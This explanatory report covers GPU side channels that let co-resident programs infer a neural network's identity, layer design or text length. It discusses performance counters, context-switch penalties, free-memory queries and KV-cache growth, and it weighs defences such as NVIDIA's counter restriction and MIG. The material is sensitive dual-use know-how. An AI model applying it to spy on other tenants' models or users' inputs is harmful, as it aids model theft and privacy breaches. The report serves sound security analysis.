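# What co-resident software can learn about a neural network from GPU side channels, and which channels confidential computing closes

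## How GPUs are shared and what a neighbouring program can observe

A graphics processing unit (GPU) performs thousands of simple calculations at the same time and is the usual processor for training and running neural networks. A data-centre GPU is expensive and a single program seldom keeps all of it busy, so operators let several programs share one GPU, or rent the GPUs of one server to different customers. The hardware and operating system are meant to stop these programs from reading each other's data, but the programs can still slow each other down. A program can learn something about its neighbour by measuring its own delays.

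A side channel is an observable by-product of a computation, such as its timing or memory use, that reveals something about secret data or code. The attacking program is called the spy, and the program it observes is called the victim. Two programs are co-resident if they run on the same GPU, or on different GPUs in one server. When the victim is a neural network, the spy may be used to recover the network's design, which can be a trade secret, or the private text and images that users send to it.

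### How a neural network runs on a GPU

*Introduction to CUDA Performance Optimization* (Elafrou and Collignon, 2024) describes the layout of the NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU. It has 132 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the units that do the computing, each with its own small cache. All the SMs share a 50 MB level-two (L2) cache, which holds recently used data, and 141 GB of device memory that delivers 4.8 TB per second. The host, meaning the server's main processor and its memory, reaches the GPU over a PCI Express link at 128 GB per second, counting both directions. NVLink, a faster connection that can join GPUs to one another, carries 900 GB per second.

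An application asks the driver, the vendor's control software on the host, to launch a GPU kernel, which is a function that runs on the GPU and is unrelated to an operating system kernel. The GPU divides the kernel into blocks of threads and places the blocks on streaming multiprocessors (SMs). NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* gives the example of a kernel with 12 blocks on a GPU with 8 SMs, each of which holds one block at a time. Eight blocks run first, then the remaining four run while half the SMs sit idle. Running time therefore increases in steps as the number of blocks grows.

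A neural network is a series of layers, and each layer runs as one or more kernels. Fully connected and convolutional layers come down to multiplying matrices, as NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* explains. Between them sit cheaper operations such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. NVIDIA estimates how long a kernel takes by comparing its memory traffic with its arithmetic. The two overlap, so the slower one sets the duration:

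T = max(bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth, operations ÷ arithmetic rate)

According to NVIDIA, the V100, an older GPU, has a memory bandwidth of about 900 GB per second and can do about 125 trillion operations per second. A layer that turns 1,024 inputs into 4,096 outputs has about 4.2 million weights (the numbers set by training), which take up 8.4 MB at two bytes each. To process a single example, the GPU must read every weight but does only two operations with each, so memory bandwidth limits the speed and the kernel takes about 9 microseconds. Doubling the number of outputs increases this to about 19 microseconds. With 512 examples in one batch, the GPU uses each weight of the original layer 512 times, so arithmetic limits the speed instead and the kernel takes about 34 microseconds.

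ReLU on the results of that batch also takes about 9 microseconds, so a spy that can measure only time could confuse it with the layer that processed a single example. But half of ReLU's memory traffic is writes, while the single-example layer writes almost nothing, so a spy that can also observe memory writes could tell them apart. These are rough estimates, because real kernels often read their inputs more than once and very small ones never fill the GPU.

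A language model repeats its sequence of kernels for each token (a word or piece of a word) it generates. It also stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache, which grows with the length of the text. A long answer therefore occupies the GPU for longer and uses more memory than a short one.

### What each way of sharing leaves in common

Operators of NVIDIA GPUs can choose from five main arrangements. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (Schieffer, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares time slicing, MPS and MIG on one H100 GPU, and NVIDIA's documentation covers most of the rest.

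| Arrangement | What each program has to itself | What the programs still have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Time slicing: programs take turns, with a context switch between turns | The SMs, for the length of its turn | SMs and caches in alternation; device memory throughout |
| Multi-Process Service (MPS): programs run at the same time | A GPU address space | L2 cache, memory capacity and bandwidth, sometimes an SM |
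| Multi-Instance GPU (MIG): the hardware divides into partitions | SMs, a share of the L2 cache and of device memory, and the paths between them | Power supply, some links to the host, and the driver if tenants run in containers |
| Virtual GPU (vGPU): each virtual machine sees a GPU of its own | A guest driver and a GPU address space | The physical GPU, or whatever MIG leaves in common if the operator combines the two |
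| One whole GPU per tenant | The entire GPU | Host memory and its controller, and any links between the GPUs |

By default, programs share a GPU through time slicing, so kernels of different programs never run simultaneously, although data copies may overlap. A spy program can still learn about its neighbour, because the caches are full of the neighbour's data when the spy's turn resumes. Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2019), in *Side Channel Attacks on GPUs*, interleaved very short spy kernels with those of a victim and found that the spy's own cache and memory readings varied with the victim's model. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* (2025) warns that this mode provides no memory or fault isolation.

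According to NVIDIA, programs sharing a GPU through MPS have had separate address spaces since the Volta generation. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024), a survey, considers MPS unsuitable for mutually distrustful tenants because its programs lack separate address spaces, which is true only of older GPUs. The survey's conclusion still holds for other reasons. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* explains that kernels from different programs may run on the same SM, and that capping one program's share does not reserve capacity for the others. By default, an MPS server accepts programs from only one user account. Operators can enable a multi-user mode, but it removes isolation between users, and a fatal error in one user's program may bring down another's. A spy running under a different account from its victim can therefore use MPS only if the operator has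 enabled this mode.

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) splits a GPU into as many as seven instances, and NVIDIA states that "one client cannot impact the work or scheduling of other clients". Schieffer and colleagues found that programs in separate instances can still slow each other through the GPU's power limit. One language-model training job running on the whole GPU drew 500 to 650 watts, below the 700-watt limit. Seven such jobs, one in each instance, together exceeded the limit, and the GPU periodically lowered its clock speed. Schieffer and colleagues call this a side channel for interference, but they measured contention, the slowdown that one program causes another by using the same hardware. They did not try to infer anything about a neighbouring program from it.

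MIG partitions can share more than power. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found that partitions on the GH200, an NVIDIA module that joins a processor and a GPU, share the hardware counters used to decide which data to move into GPU memory. Tenants in containers also share one driver. A vGPU would give each tenant a separate guest driver, but NVIDIA does not support vGPU on the Arm processors that the GH200 uses. Operators can also time-slice a partition, or subdivide it so that several programs share its L2 cache. Knowing that a product uses MIG is therefore not enough to determine what two tenants share.

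When each tenant has a whole GPU, tenants do not share SMs, L2 cache or device memory. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* that the GPUs still send their traffic to host memory through the same memory controller.

It is harder to establish how often unrelated customers share hardware under each arrangement. Cloud providers rent single GPUs in one server to different customers. On Azure's managed Kubernetes service, Microsoft recommends MIG for production work and time slicing for experiments, and it leaves customers to set up time slicing and MPS themselves. Programs that share a GPU through time slicing or MPS may therefore often belong to the same organisation, which makes spying less likely, though a compromised program could still spy on the others.

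### What a spy can measure, and why a covert channel proves less

Naghibijouybari's group listed three measurements available to an ordinary program. It can track the victim's memory allocations by repeatedly querying the driver for the amount of free device memory, and it can time its own operations. In 2019 it could also read performance counters, which are hardware registers that count events such as cache misses or memory writes. A program can read only the counts for its own kernels, but its count of cache misses rises if the victim has pushed the program's data out of the cache. Song and colleagues note, in describing their test machines, that NVIDIA's default policy now restricts these counters to administrators.

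Telemetry is another source of information. The driver or a management controller reports power, temperature, clock speed and utilisation, but only coarsely. Schieffer's team read power every 20 milliseconds, long enough for nearly 600 consecutive kernels of 34 microseconds each. Readings at that rate can show how a program's overall activity changes over time, but not its individual kernels.

Many papers report a covert channel, a hidden link between two cooperating programs that are not supposed to communicate, before they report a side channel. A covert channel shows that a shared resource leaks, but not that anyone can spy on an unwilling victim, because the sender deliberately makes its signal easy to detect. In the experiment by Song's team, the sender wrote to many pages of host memory to signal a one and paused to signal a zero, and the receiver read 20 bits per second almost without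 error. However, the team could not detect a production language-model server whose memory traffic came in short bursts. Naghibijouybari's group had earlier found a similar gap on a single GPU. Cooperating programs could signal through individual cache sets, but a normal victim runs so many threads through such small caches that the signal becomes noisy, so the group used aggregate counts instead.

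### Three attackers and four secrets

In most of the literature, the attacker is an unprivileged program on the same GPU that does nothing the system forbids. A tenant in a neighbouring MIG partition also counts as this kind of attacker. The experiments usually begin with the spy and victim already on the same hardware. Naghibijouybari and colleagues, for example, treat placing the spy on the victim's GPU as a separate problem that others have studied.

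A tenant on another GPU in the server has less access. In Song's study, such a tenant can run ordinary code on its own GPU and time reads of its own host memory, but it has no administrator rights and cannot use performance counters or send requests to the victim's model.

The host's administrator, or an intruder with the same powers, controls the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), and can pause the victim or decide when it runs. On an ordinary server, this attacker can read the victim's memory directly and has no need of side channels. Side channels become useful when encryption prevents this, as in a confidential virtual machine combined with NVIDIA's confidential computing mode for GPUs. Another group of attackers has physical access and can measure the hardware with probes. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi,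 2025) surveys these physical attacks, including one that recovered weights from a GPU's electromagnetic emissions, as well as software attacks.

The same survey sorts what attackers want into architecture, parameters and inputs. Architecture covers two quite different achievements, so four secrets are worth keeping apart:

- **Which known model is running.** The spy records traces of candidate models beforehand and looks for a match, a method called fingerprinting. If the model is public, its name is enough to download the rest.
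- **The layers and dimensions of an unknown model.** Here the spy has no complete trace to match and must work out the design piece by piece.
- **The weights.** Large models have billions of them. In the formula above, time depends on how many weights a layer has and not on their values, so ordinary timing says little about them. Networks that skip multiplications by zero are an exception, and Mohammadi and colleagues cite a timing attack on such networks.
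- **Inputs and outputs.** A spy may learn a coarse property, such as the length of an answer, without learning a word of the text.

### Reading accuracy on a closed list

Fingerprinting studies report the share of traces that a classifier assigns to the right entry on a fixed list. That share means little without the length of the list. Nazaraliyev and colleagues told ten GPU programs apart with 94 percent accuracy, where blind guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. Naghibijouybari's group identified 200 websites from a browser's use of GPU memory with about 90 percent accuracy, where guessing would score 0.5 percent. The lower score is the more impressive one. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a language model refused a request, a coin already scores 50 percent, and the best result of Song and colleagues, 0.955, has to be read against that. (Theirs is balanced accuracy,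 the average of the success rates on refused and on answered requests.)

A classifier with a closed list of models also works only when the victim's model is on the list. Suppose it is trained on ten models and identifies them with 94 percent accuracy, but only 20 of the next 100 programs on the GPU use one of the ten. It will label about 19 of those 20 correctly. If it has no "none of these" output, it will mislabel the other 80, so only about 19 of its 100 labels will be correct.

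Recovering an unknown design is much harder than picking a network from a short list. If a network has 20 layers, and each layer can be one of four types and have one of 16 widths, there are 64 possibilities per layer and 64^20, or roughly 10^36, possible networks. A spy that gets each layer right 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, reconstructs the whole network correctly in only 36 percent of attempts. It still learns far more than the classifier that picks from a list of ten with 94 percent accuracy, and most of its incorrect reconstructions are close to the true design.

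Some attacks pick a value from a fixed list of candidates, though their results can look like recovery of an unknown value. Naghibijouybari and colleagues inferred the size of a network's input layer, between 64 and 65,536 neurons, with a precision of 88.6 percent. How hard that was depends partly on how many sizes in that range were candidates. If only powers of two counted, there would be 11 candidates and a random guess would be right 9 percent of the time. If every whole number counted, there would be 65,473. The spacing between candidates also matters, because doubling a layer can roughly double its memory traffic, while adding one neuron to a thousand would change the traffic too little to distinguish from noise.

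## Performance counters: from counting neurons to recovering the order of layers

Performance counters help programmers find out why their code is slow. For each kernel, NVIDIA's profiling tools show how many reads missed the cache and how long instructions waited. In *Rendered Insecure* (2018), Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues used these tools to spy on a neural network running on the same GPU. They believed theirs were the first general side-channel attacks on GPUs. That paper and its extended version, *Side Channel Attacks on GPUs* (Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2019), also describe attacks that track free device memory and need no counters.

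### Estimating the size of an input layer

A program could read counts only for its own kernels, so the researchers had to make the spy's kernels sensitive to the victim's activity. They ran both programs at the same time through MPS and used earlier work on how the GPU schedules blocks to place at least one block of spy threads on every SM. Some spy threads read from different parts of the cache, some read device memory, and others kept the arithmetic units busy. Whenever the victim used one of these resources, the spy's threads lost cached data or had to wait, which changed the spy's counts.

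The victim was the back-propagation program from Rodinia, a collection of GPU benchmarks. Back-propagation is the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights during training. The researchers varied only the number of neurons in the input layer, from 64 to 65,536, and recorded ten runs at each size. The spy launched several hundred short kernels in a row, enough to cover one whole victim kernel, and read its counters at the end of each. A trace covered 100 spy kernels, so it contained 100 readings of every counter.

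The group then reduced each series to a few summary values: the minimum, maximum, average, slope, standard deviation, skew and kurtosis. Skew measures how lopsided a set of readings is, and kurtosis how sharply it peaks. To choose among these values, the researchers calculated the information gain of each, which is the amount by which knowing the value reduces uncertainty about the layer's size:

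gain = H(size) − H(size, given the value)

H is the uncertainty in bits. If there were 11 equally likely sizes, H(size) would be about 3.5 bits. A summary value that separated only the six smallest sizes from the five largest would remove about 1 bit, so the spy would need several such values to identify the exact size. The group kept the best 20. These counters ranked highest:

| Counter | What it measures | Most informative summary values |
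|---|---|---|
| Device memory write transactions | Writes that reach device memory | Skew, standard deviation, mean, kurtosis |
| Memory read sectors | Read requests sent to the memory chips | Skew, kurtosis |
| Unified cache throughput | Bytes per second passing through the cache | Skew, standard deviation |
| Issue stall | Delays before instructions can start | Skew, standard deviation |
| L2 misses | Reads and writes that the L2 cache cannot serve | Kurtosis |

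The average appears only once in this table, and an example shows why the shape of the readings can be more useful. Suppose each spy kernel normally causes 1,000 memory writes, but 1,500 while the victim is running. If a small input layer keeps the victim busy during 10 of the 100 spy kernels, the average is 1,050 and the readings are strongly skewed, because only ten are high. If a larger layer keeps it busy during 50 of them, the average rises to 1,250 and the skew disappears. The skew here depends only on how long the victim ran, so adding 300 writes per kernel instead of 500 would change the averages but not the skew.

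The group tried three classifiers, and the best was nearest neighbours, which compares a new trace with the recorded ones and takes a vote among the three most similar. Its average precision was 88.6 percent, meaning that when it named a size it was usually right. Its average recall, the share of traces from each size that it labelled correctly, was 86.3 percent. The F-measure combines the two:

F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

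Nearest neighbours had an average F-measure of 86.6 percent. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, reached 85.5 percent, and naive Bayes, which treats every summary value as independent evidence, reached 80.0 percent.

Nearest neighbours led the next best classifier, the random forest, by only 1.3 points of recall, and that gap may come from very few traces. If the sizes were the 11 powers of two in the range, the whole data set would contain 110 traces, and one more correct answer would raise recall by 0.9 points.

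The test conditions also favoured the spy. The researchers used ten-fold cross-validation, which trains a classifier on nine tenths of the traces and tests it on the rest, in rotation. For each test trace, the classifier had therefore been trained on about nine runs of the same program, at the same size, on the same card, a low-end desktop GeForce GTX 745. The researchers verified that the leaks also existed on a Tesla K40 and a Titan V, but reported results only for the GTX 745.

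A real attacker would have to work out much more than the experimenters did, since they knew in advance which program was running and had only one number to estimate. The experiment did not recover the number of layers, their types or their order, and the victim was a benchmark program, not a model built with a framework such as PyTorch. In the 2019 version, Naghibijouybari and colleagues call the attack a proof of concept and say they believe the same principles extend to other models. The attack also relied on MPS, so the spy would have to run under the victim's account unless the operator had enabled the multi-user mode.

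### What a context switch leaves behind

Without MPS, programs share the GPU through time slicing. In the interleaving experiment mentioned earlier, Naghibijouybari and colleagues found that each context switch left a penalty in the counts of the spy's next kernel, but they gave no success rate for inferring anything from it.

Their attack on web browsers is better evidence that programs leak information when they take turns on the GPU. The group found that compute kernels and graphics operations never ran at the same time, so the spy could take readings only between the browser's drawing operations. It still identified, with 93 percent precision, which of 200 websites the browser was showing, using counters for memory reads, L2 activity and instructions issued. But a page takes far longer to draw than most neural network layers take to run, so this spy had more time to collect readings.

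In 2020, Wei and colleagues used context switches to recover the layers of a neural network, in an attack called Leaky DNN (deep neural network). The attacker cannot see the victim's model or code but can run its own kernels on the same GPU. In their survey, Mohammadi and colleagues write that the attacker collects timing traces, while Wang and Oswald write in theirs that it exploits the penalties that context switches leave on performance counters. Wang and Oswald's description is probably more exact, because the attacker used CUPTI, NVIDIA's programming interface for profiling tools, and the penalty had already appeared in cache and memory counters in the 2019 experiments.

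In the L2 cache, for example, the weights and inputs of the victim's layer push out the spy's data, and the spy counts the resulting misses when its next turn begins. Different types of layer cause different disturbances. A fully connected layer reads many weights, while a pooling layer, which shrinks an image by keeping one value from each small patch, has none.

The size of the cache affects how much a spy can learn from cache misses. The Tesla K40 has a 1.5 MB L2 cache. The layer of 4.2 million weights described earlier takes up 8.4 MB, so it could replace everything in that cache. A layer twice as large could do no more, and the spy would count the same number of misses for both. In an H200's 50 MB cache, the smaller layer would take up about a sixth of the space and the larger one about a third. A bigger cache may therefore help a spy tell large layers apart, but newer GPUs also finish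 each layer sooner, which leaves less time to take readings.

### How Leaky DNN turns readings into layers

Many layers finish within tens of microseconds, so several can run during one of the victim's turns, and the spy then gets a single reading for all of them. Leaky DNN therefore slows the victim down. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, the attacker runs several lightweight kernels at once, which makes each of the victim's layers take longer and gives the spy time for more readings.

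For example, suppose a layer needs 1 millisecond of GPU time, and seven spy kernels each get as much time as the victim. The layer then takes about 8 milliseconds to finish, and a spy that reads its counters every millisecond gets about eight readings instead of one. The extra readings help only if the victim runs between them, because the counters show nothing new while the victim is waiting.

Slowing the victim down also makes the attack easier to notice, because the owner of a job that takes several times longer than usual may investigate. Mohammadi and colleagues note more generally that active attacks, which deliberately disturb the victim to increase the leak, often leave detectable traces.

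The attacker now has a long series of readings and has to work out which layer produced each one. To do this, it trains LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) on traces from networks whose layers it already knows. An LSTM is a neural network that processes a series step by step and keeps information about earlier steps, which helps because a reading that is ambiguous by itself can be clear from the readings around it.

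Some LSTMs identify the type of layer behind each reading. If six successive readings are labeled convolution, convolution, pooling, convolution, fully connected and fully connected, the spy can conclude that the network has a convolutional layer, a pooling layer, another convolutional layer and at least one fully connected layer. The last two readings could come from one layer or two, because the labels do not mark the boundary between adjacent layers of the same type.

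Separate LSTMs estimate the hyperparameters, which here are the design choices that fix a layer's dimensions. For a fully connected layer, this is the number of neurons. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image, and its hyperparameters are the number of filters, their size and their stride, which is how far they move at each step.

Finally, the attacker corrects mistakes using rules about how people usually design networks. For example, convolutional layers typically come before pooling layers, so a pooling layer at the start of the sequence is probably an error.

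### How much of the design the spy recovers

Mohammadi and colleagues report that Leaky DNN reconstructed well-known networks such as the image-recognition models ZFNet (2013) and VGG16 (2014) "with high precision", but they give no percentages. VGG16 has 13 convolutional layers, with three values to estimate for each, and 3 fully connected layers, with one value each. Even if the spy already knows the order of the layers, it has to get 42 values right. Accuracy of either 95 or 99 percent per value could be called "high precision", but if errors are independent, the spy would recover the whole design in about 12 percent of attempts at 95 percent accuracy and about 66 percent at 99 percent.

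The same survey gives a more useful measure, the number of possible designs left, for Cache Telepathy, an attack on networks that run on a CPU. The attacker shares the CPU's cache with the victim and watches for calls to particular functions in a mathematics library. The pattern of calls reveals the dimensions of each matrix, and the attacker can calculate the design from these. If a layer has 64 input channels and its filter matrix measures 64 by 576, each filter covers 576 ÷ 64 = 9 positions, so the filters are 3 by 3. Cache Telepathy reduced the possible designs for VGG16 from 5.4 × 10^12 to 16, few enough to try them all. For ResNet-50, a more complicated network in which some connections skip layers, it reduced them from 6 × 10^46 to 512.

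Leaky DNN's design rules probably worked well on VGG16 because that network is regular, with 3 by 3 filters in every convolutional layer. A company's secret design may be valuable because it is unusual, and the rules could then replace a correct reading of a layer with a more conventional one. ZFNet and VGG16 also lack connections that skip layers and the attention layers used in language models, so success with them is little evidence that the method would work on a current language model.

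*InferNet* (Anwar, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leaky DNN also needs the victim to be training. Training runs the same layers for every batch of examples, often thousands of times, so the spy can record the same design repeatedly. A finished model that answers occasional requests gives the spy fewer chances to record. However, that model may stay in service for months, whereas Leaky DNN works only if the spy is on the right GPU during the training run.

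The surveys also disagree about where the spy runs. Mohammadi and colleagues say both programs run on the same GPU instance in a cloud, while Wang and Oswald say they run in different virtual machines. The spy's location affects how practical the attack is today, because its access to counters depends on who administers the system it runs on.

### InferNet: matching totals instead of a time series

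Anwar and colleagues argue that attacks based on time series are fragile. System noise can obscure the pattern, and an operator could defeat them by launching kernels in a random order or making the readings less precise. InferNet instead uses totals for a whole run, as did the earlier EZClone attack in O'Brien Weiss's *A Model Extraction Attack on Deep Neural Networks Running on GPUs* (2023).

InferNet gets its data from nvprof, an NVIDIA profiling tool, in a mode that adds up all the activity in a run. The profile lists the kernels the victim's program used, with summary statistics such as their execution times. Anwar and colleagues combine this profile with records of memory operations and with system readings such as memory use, clock speed and power.

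The kernel names are especially revealing. Anwar and colleagues found that each combination of layer type and size corresponds to a specific kernel call. An image network therefore produces a different list of kernel names from a text network, and two versions of the same network usually produce different lists too. The three most informative kernel features were enough for almost perfect accuracy.

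The team profiled 90 models on two GPUs, a Tesla T4 on the hosted programming service Google Colaboratory and a Quadro RTX 8000 in a separate server. With the complete profile, InferNet identified the model correctly every time, compared with about 1 percent of the time for random guessing. It also scored 100 percent on modified versions of the architectures. The earlier studies in the team's comparison chose from only 5 to 20 models.

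The list of 90 models is less varied than its length suggests. Sixty come from PyTorch and 30 from the TensorFlow framework, and several model families appear in both. Eighty of the 90 process images, and the other ten are language models, including BERT, GPT and Gemma.

Accuracy fell to 75 percent when the attack moved between GPUs, even though the T4 and the RTX 8000 both belong to NVIDIA's Turing generation. An attacker would probably need to collect new profiles to target a Hopper or Blackwell GPU. Anwar and colleagues found that training on data from several environments can improve the results substantially.

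Totals also don't record the order of layers. Two networks that ran the same kernels the same number of times, but in a different order, would have almost identical profiles. InferNet can still report an architecture because it picks a known model from its list, and the order of that model's layers is public. Anwar and colleagues call this architecture extraction, but it is fingerprinting, so InferNet's perfect score is not directly comparable with Leaky DNN's results.

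For many victims, though, an attacker may only need to learn the model's name. Anwar and colleagues point out that developers now commonly take a public pretrained model, add a few layers and train it further on their own data. An attacker who identifies the public model knows most of the design.

### Who could obtain such a profile

The spies in the earlier attacks read counts for their own kernels and inferred the victim's activity from how it disturbed those counts. InferNet requires a profile of the victim's kernels, which is a far more direct source of information. Anwar and colleagues say the attacker needs neither physical access nor root (administrator) privileges "in deployments that expose profiling interfaces".

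A program sharing a GPU does not normally have permission to profile software running in another account, container or virtual machine. This was true even in 2018, when any user could read performance counters. A successful test on Google Colaboratory does not show otherwise, because it involves profiling a model one has launched oneself rather than another customer's.

InferNet is therefore a more realistic threat from someone who already has access on the victim's side, such as a colleague using the same account or an intruder who has taken over a monitoring tool. These attackers may have easier ways to find out which model is running, such as looking at the program's files. The attack would be more useful where those files reveal little, as when a developer distributes a model as a compiled program, which makes its design harder to read. Anwar and colleagues set out to identify models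 in this form too. A customer running such a program on their own GPU could profile it without spying on a neighbour.

### Restricting counters to administrators

Naghibijouybari and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA. In 2018, they understood that NVIDIA would release a patch letting administrators block ordinary users' programs from reading performance counters. By the 2019 version of their paper, NVIDIA had published a security advisory and applied for an entry, CVE-2018-6260, in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Song and colleagues noted in 2026 that the restriction is now the default.

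NVIDIA's rule is stricter than the defence the researchers had proposed. They recognised that removing access to the counters would stop the attack completely, but legitimate programs use counters to improve their performance, so they suggested limiting how often a program could take readings or making the readings less precise. They tested both measures on free-memory readings but not on counters, where they expected them to work as well. NVIDIA's rule removes the need to decide how coarse a reading must be to be safe, but developers who share a machine now need an administrator's help to tune their code.

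Under the default policy, an ordinary user can no longer collect the counter readings used against the Rodinia program, or those that Leaky DNN needs. An administrator of the same operating system still could, but has more direct ways to spy.

The policy protects less in some settings:

- **Shared machines with the restriction turned off.** An administrator may do this so that developers can profile their programs. If the tenants run in containers and share the host's driver, any of them may then be able to read counters.
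- **Containers with administrator powers.** Being the administrator inside a container does not normally make someone an administrator of the host. But an operator can start a container with such powers, and a spy inside it could then pass the driver's check.
- **Virtual machines.** Customers administer their own virtual machines, so a rule that reserves counters for administrators does not restrict them there. This matters little if each customer has a whole GPU. If two virtual machines share one, as in Wang and Oswald's description of Leaky DNN, the protection depends on whether the host lets its guests use the counters.

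NVIDIA's policy also covers only NVIDIA's products. In 2019, Naghibijouybari and colleagues verified that similar attacks were possible on integrated GPUs, which share memory with the main processor, naming those from Intel and Qualcomm as examples. Counters elsewhere in a server can also leak information. *NVBleed* (2025) identified programs with 97.8 percent accuracy from the counters of NVLink, which connects GPUs.

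Other defences try to prevent the leak instead of hiding the readings. Naghibijouybari and colleagues mention a proposal to detect contention between a spy and a victim and then divide each SM between them. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that dummy operations could protect against context-switch attacks by making different computations look alike, though they would slow the victim down. Restricting the counters doesn't slow the victim down, but it leaves the contention in place. The spy's kernels still take longer when the victim has pushed their data out of the cache, and a program needs no special permission to time its own work.

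## Memory allocation and footprint: inferring layers from how much memory a model uses

A program needs no special permission to check how much GPU memory is free. CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, provides the function cudaMemGetInfo for this, and graphics programs can get the same figure through an extension to OpenGL, a common drawing interface. Programs use it to check whether their data will fit. The figure covers the whole GPU, so it falls when any program allocates memory and rises when any program releases it.

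A spy that repeats the query can work out when other programs on the GPU allocate memory and how much. If free memory drops from 40,000 MiB to 39,968 MiB between two readings, other programs have taken 32 MiB more than they released. (A mebibyte, or MiB, is 1,048,576 bytes.) The spy can't see which program took the memory or what it stored there.

In some ways this channel is easier to use than performance counters. The spy doesn't have to run kernels at the same time as the victim, so it can work under time slicing, where programs keep their data in device memory while they wait their turn. NVIDIA's restriction on counters also doesn't cover free-memory queries. But the spy and victim must share a pool of memory. The spy can't observe a tenant that has a whole GPU to itself, and it shouldn't be able to observe one in another MIG partition, because each partition has its own share of memory.

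### Tests on a web browser

The 2018 and 2019 tests of this channel targeted a web browser, not a neural network. Naghibijouybari and colleagues used free-memory readings only against Chrome, and they used counters against the Rodinia program.

When Chrome renders a page on the GPU, the objects on the page take up GPU memory. Pages differ in the number and size of their objects, so each page produces its own sequence of allocations. Google's home page caused about 50 allocations and Amazon's about 120. The researchers loaded the front pages of 200 popular websites ten times each while the spy recorded the changes in GPU memory use. They reduced each trace to summary values, much as they had with counters, and a random forest identified the site with 90.4 percent precision.

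This result depended heavily on the browser's settings and window size. The researchers had turned on an option that makes the GPU draw more of each page, and with Chrome's default settings at the time, precision was only 59 percent. A classifier trained on full-screen pages scored below 10 percent on other window sizes, so the researchers built another classifier to estimate the window size first, then used one trained for that size. This brought precision to between 92 and 94 percent on 100 sites. A neural network's batch size could cause a similar problem, because the same layers need more memory to process more examples at once.

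Free-memory readings can also be used to time events precisely. When a user typed into Facebook's password box, Chrome redrew the box after every key press, and free memory fell by 1,024 KB each time. The intervals between these drops matched the real intervals between 250 key presses with an average error below 0.1 percent and a standard deviation of 3.1 percent, or about 6 milliseconds.

### From the size of an allocation to the shape of a layer

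These experiments do not show that a spy can recover a network's layers from free-memory readings. But we can roughly estimate what a spy could learn if the victim allocated memory for each layer separately, using simple arithmetic.

A dense layer, which is another name for a fully connected layer, has one weight for every pair of input and output. With 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs and two bytes per weight, it takes up:

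4,096 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 33,554,432 bytes = 32 MiB

A spy program that knows only that a layer takes up 32 MiB can't determine the layer's shape. At two bytes per weight, the layer could have 2,048 inputs and 8,192 outputs, or 4,096 of each. If both widths must lie between 1,024 and 16,384, five combinations of inputs and outputs take up exactly 32 MiB. The spy may not know the number format either, and at one byte per weight, the layer could have 4,096 inputs and 8,192 outputs. Rounding adds more candidates. If the driver allocates memory in units of 2 MiB, a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,096 outputs at two bytes per weight needs 31.25 MiB but also appears as 32 MiB.

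The order of the allocations helps, because the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Suppose a spy sees three dense layers of 32, 64 and 16 MiB, and knows that each weight takes two bytes and that every width is a power of two between 1,024 and 16,384. Taken separately, the layers have five, four and four possible shapes, which makes 80 combinations. Only three of them fit together:

- 1,024 → 16,384 → 2,048 → 4,096
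- 2,048 → 8,192 → 4,096 → 2,048
- 4,096 → 4,096 → 8,192 → 1,024

If the spy also knows how many inputs or outputs the whole network has, only one remains.

The timing of a memory allocation can show what kind of data it holds. *SeaLLM* (2025), a system for running several language models on shared GPUs, divides a model's memory into weights, activations (the intermediate results that layers pass to one another) and the KV cache. For a given model and batch size, the weights and activations need a fairly stable amount of memory, while the KV cache changes as the model runs. An allocation made at startup therefore probably holds weights, one made and freed with each request probably holds activations, and one that keeps growing while the model generates text is probably the KV cache.

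A spy with a list of known models can narrow the choice further. Language models usually repeat the same block of layers many times, so if a sequence of allocations occurs 32 times, the model probably has 32 blocks. The spy can also rule out every model on its list whose total size doesn't match the memory used, which is 16 GB for a model with eight billion weights of two bytes each. Training a public model further on private data changes the values of its weights but not their number, so memory readings could identify the public model but not show whether the victim had retrained it.

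### How the KV cache reveals the length of a text

The size of the KV cache depends on the text as well as on the model. *PRISM* (2026), a proposal for optical hardware that speeds up access to the cache, gives a formula for its size. For a single token, this becomes:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value

The formula starts with 2 because the cache stores both keys and values. KV heads are the parallel parts of an attention layer that each store their own keys and values, and the head dimension is how many numbers each key or value contains. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128. At two bytes per number, every token adds 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB. A text of 128,000 tokens therefore needs about 16 GB of cache, roughly as much memory as the model's weights.

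A model with 64 layers and 4 KV heads would also add 128 KiB per token, so the spy can't identify the design from the rate of growth. The amount of growth could still reveal how long a text is. If free memory changes in steps of 2 MiB, the spy sees one step for every 16 tokens. Some older models would reveal the length more precisely. *vToken* (2026), a paper on managing KV caches, gives the example of a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters, whose cache grows by 800 KiB per token, so one 2 MiB step corresponds to only two or three tokens.

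These figures are for a program that packs the keys and values of all layers together. A program could instead keep separate arrays for each layer's keys and values. Llama-3.1-8B would then have 64 arrays, each growing by 2 KiB per token. All of them would fill a 2 MiB unit after 1,024 tokens, so free memory would fall by 128 MiB at once and then stay level for the next 1,024 tokens. The spy would learn much less about the length of the text but more about the model's design. A model with 64 layers and 4 KV heads would have 128 arrays, and free memory would fall by 256 MiB every 2,048 tokens.

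To convert memory into tokens, the spy must also know which model is running. Growth of 20 MiB could mean 160 tokens from Llama-3.1-8B or about 26 from the older LLaMA model. A busy server also answers many requests at once, so free memory shows only the total growth of their caches.

### Recognising model families on small devices

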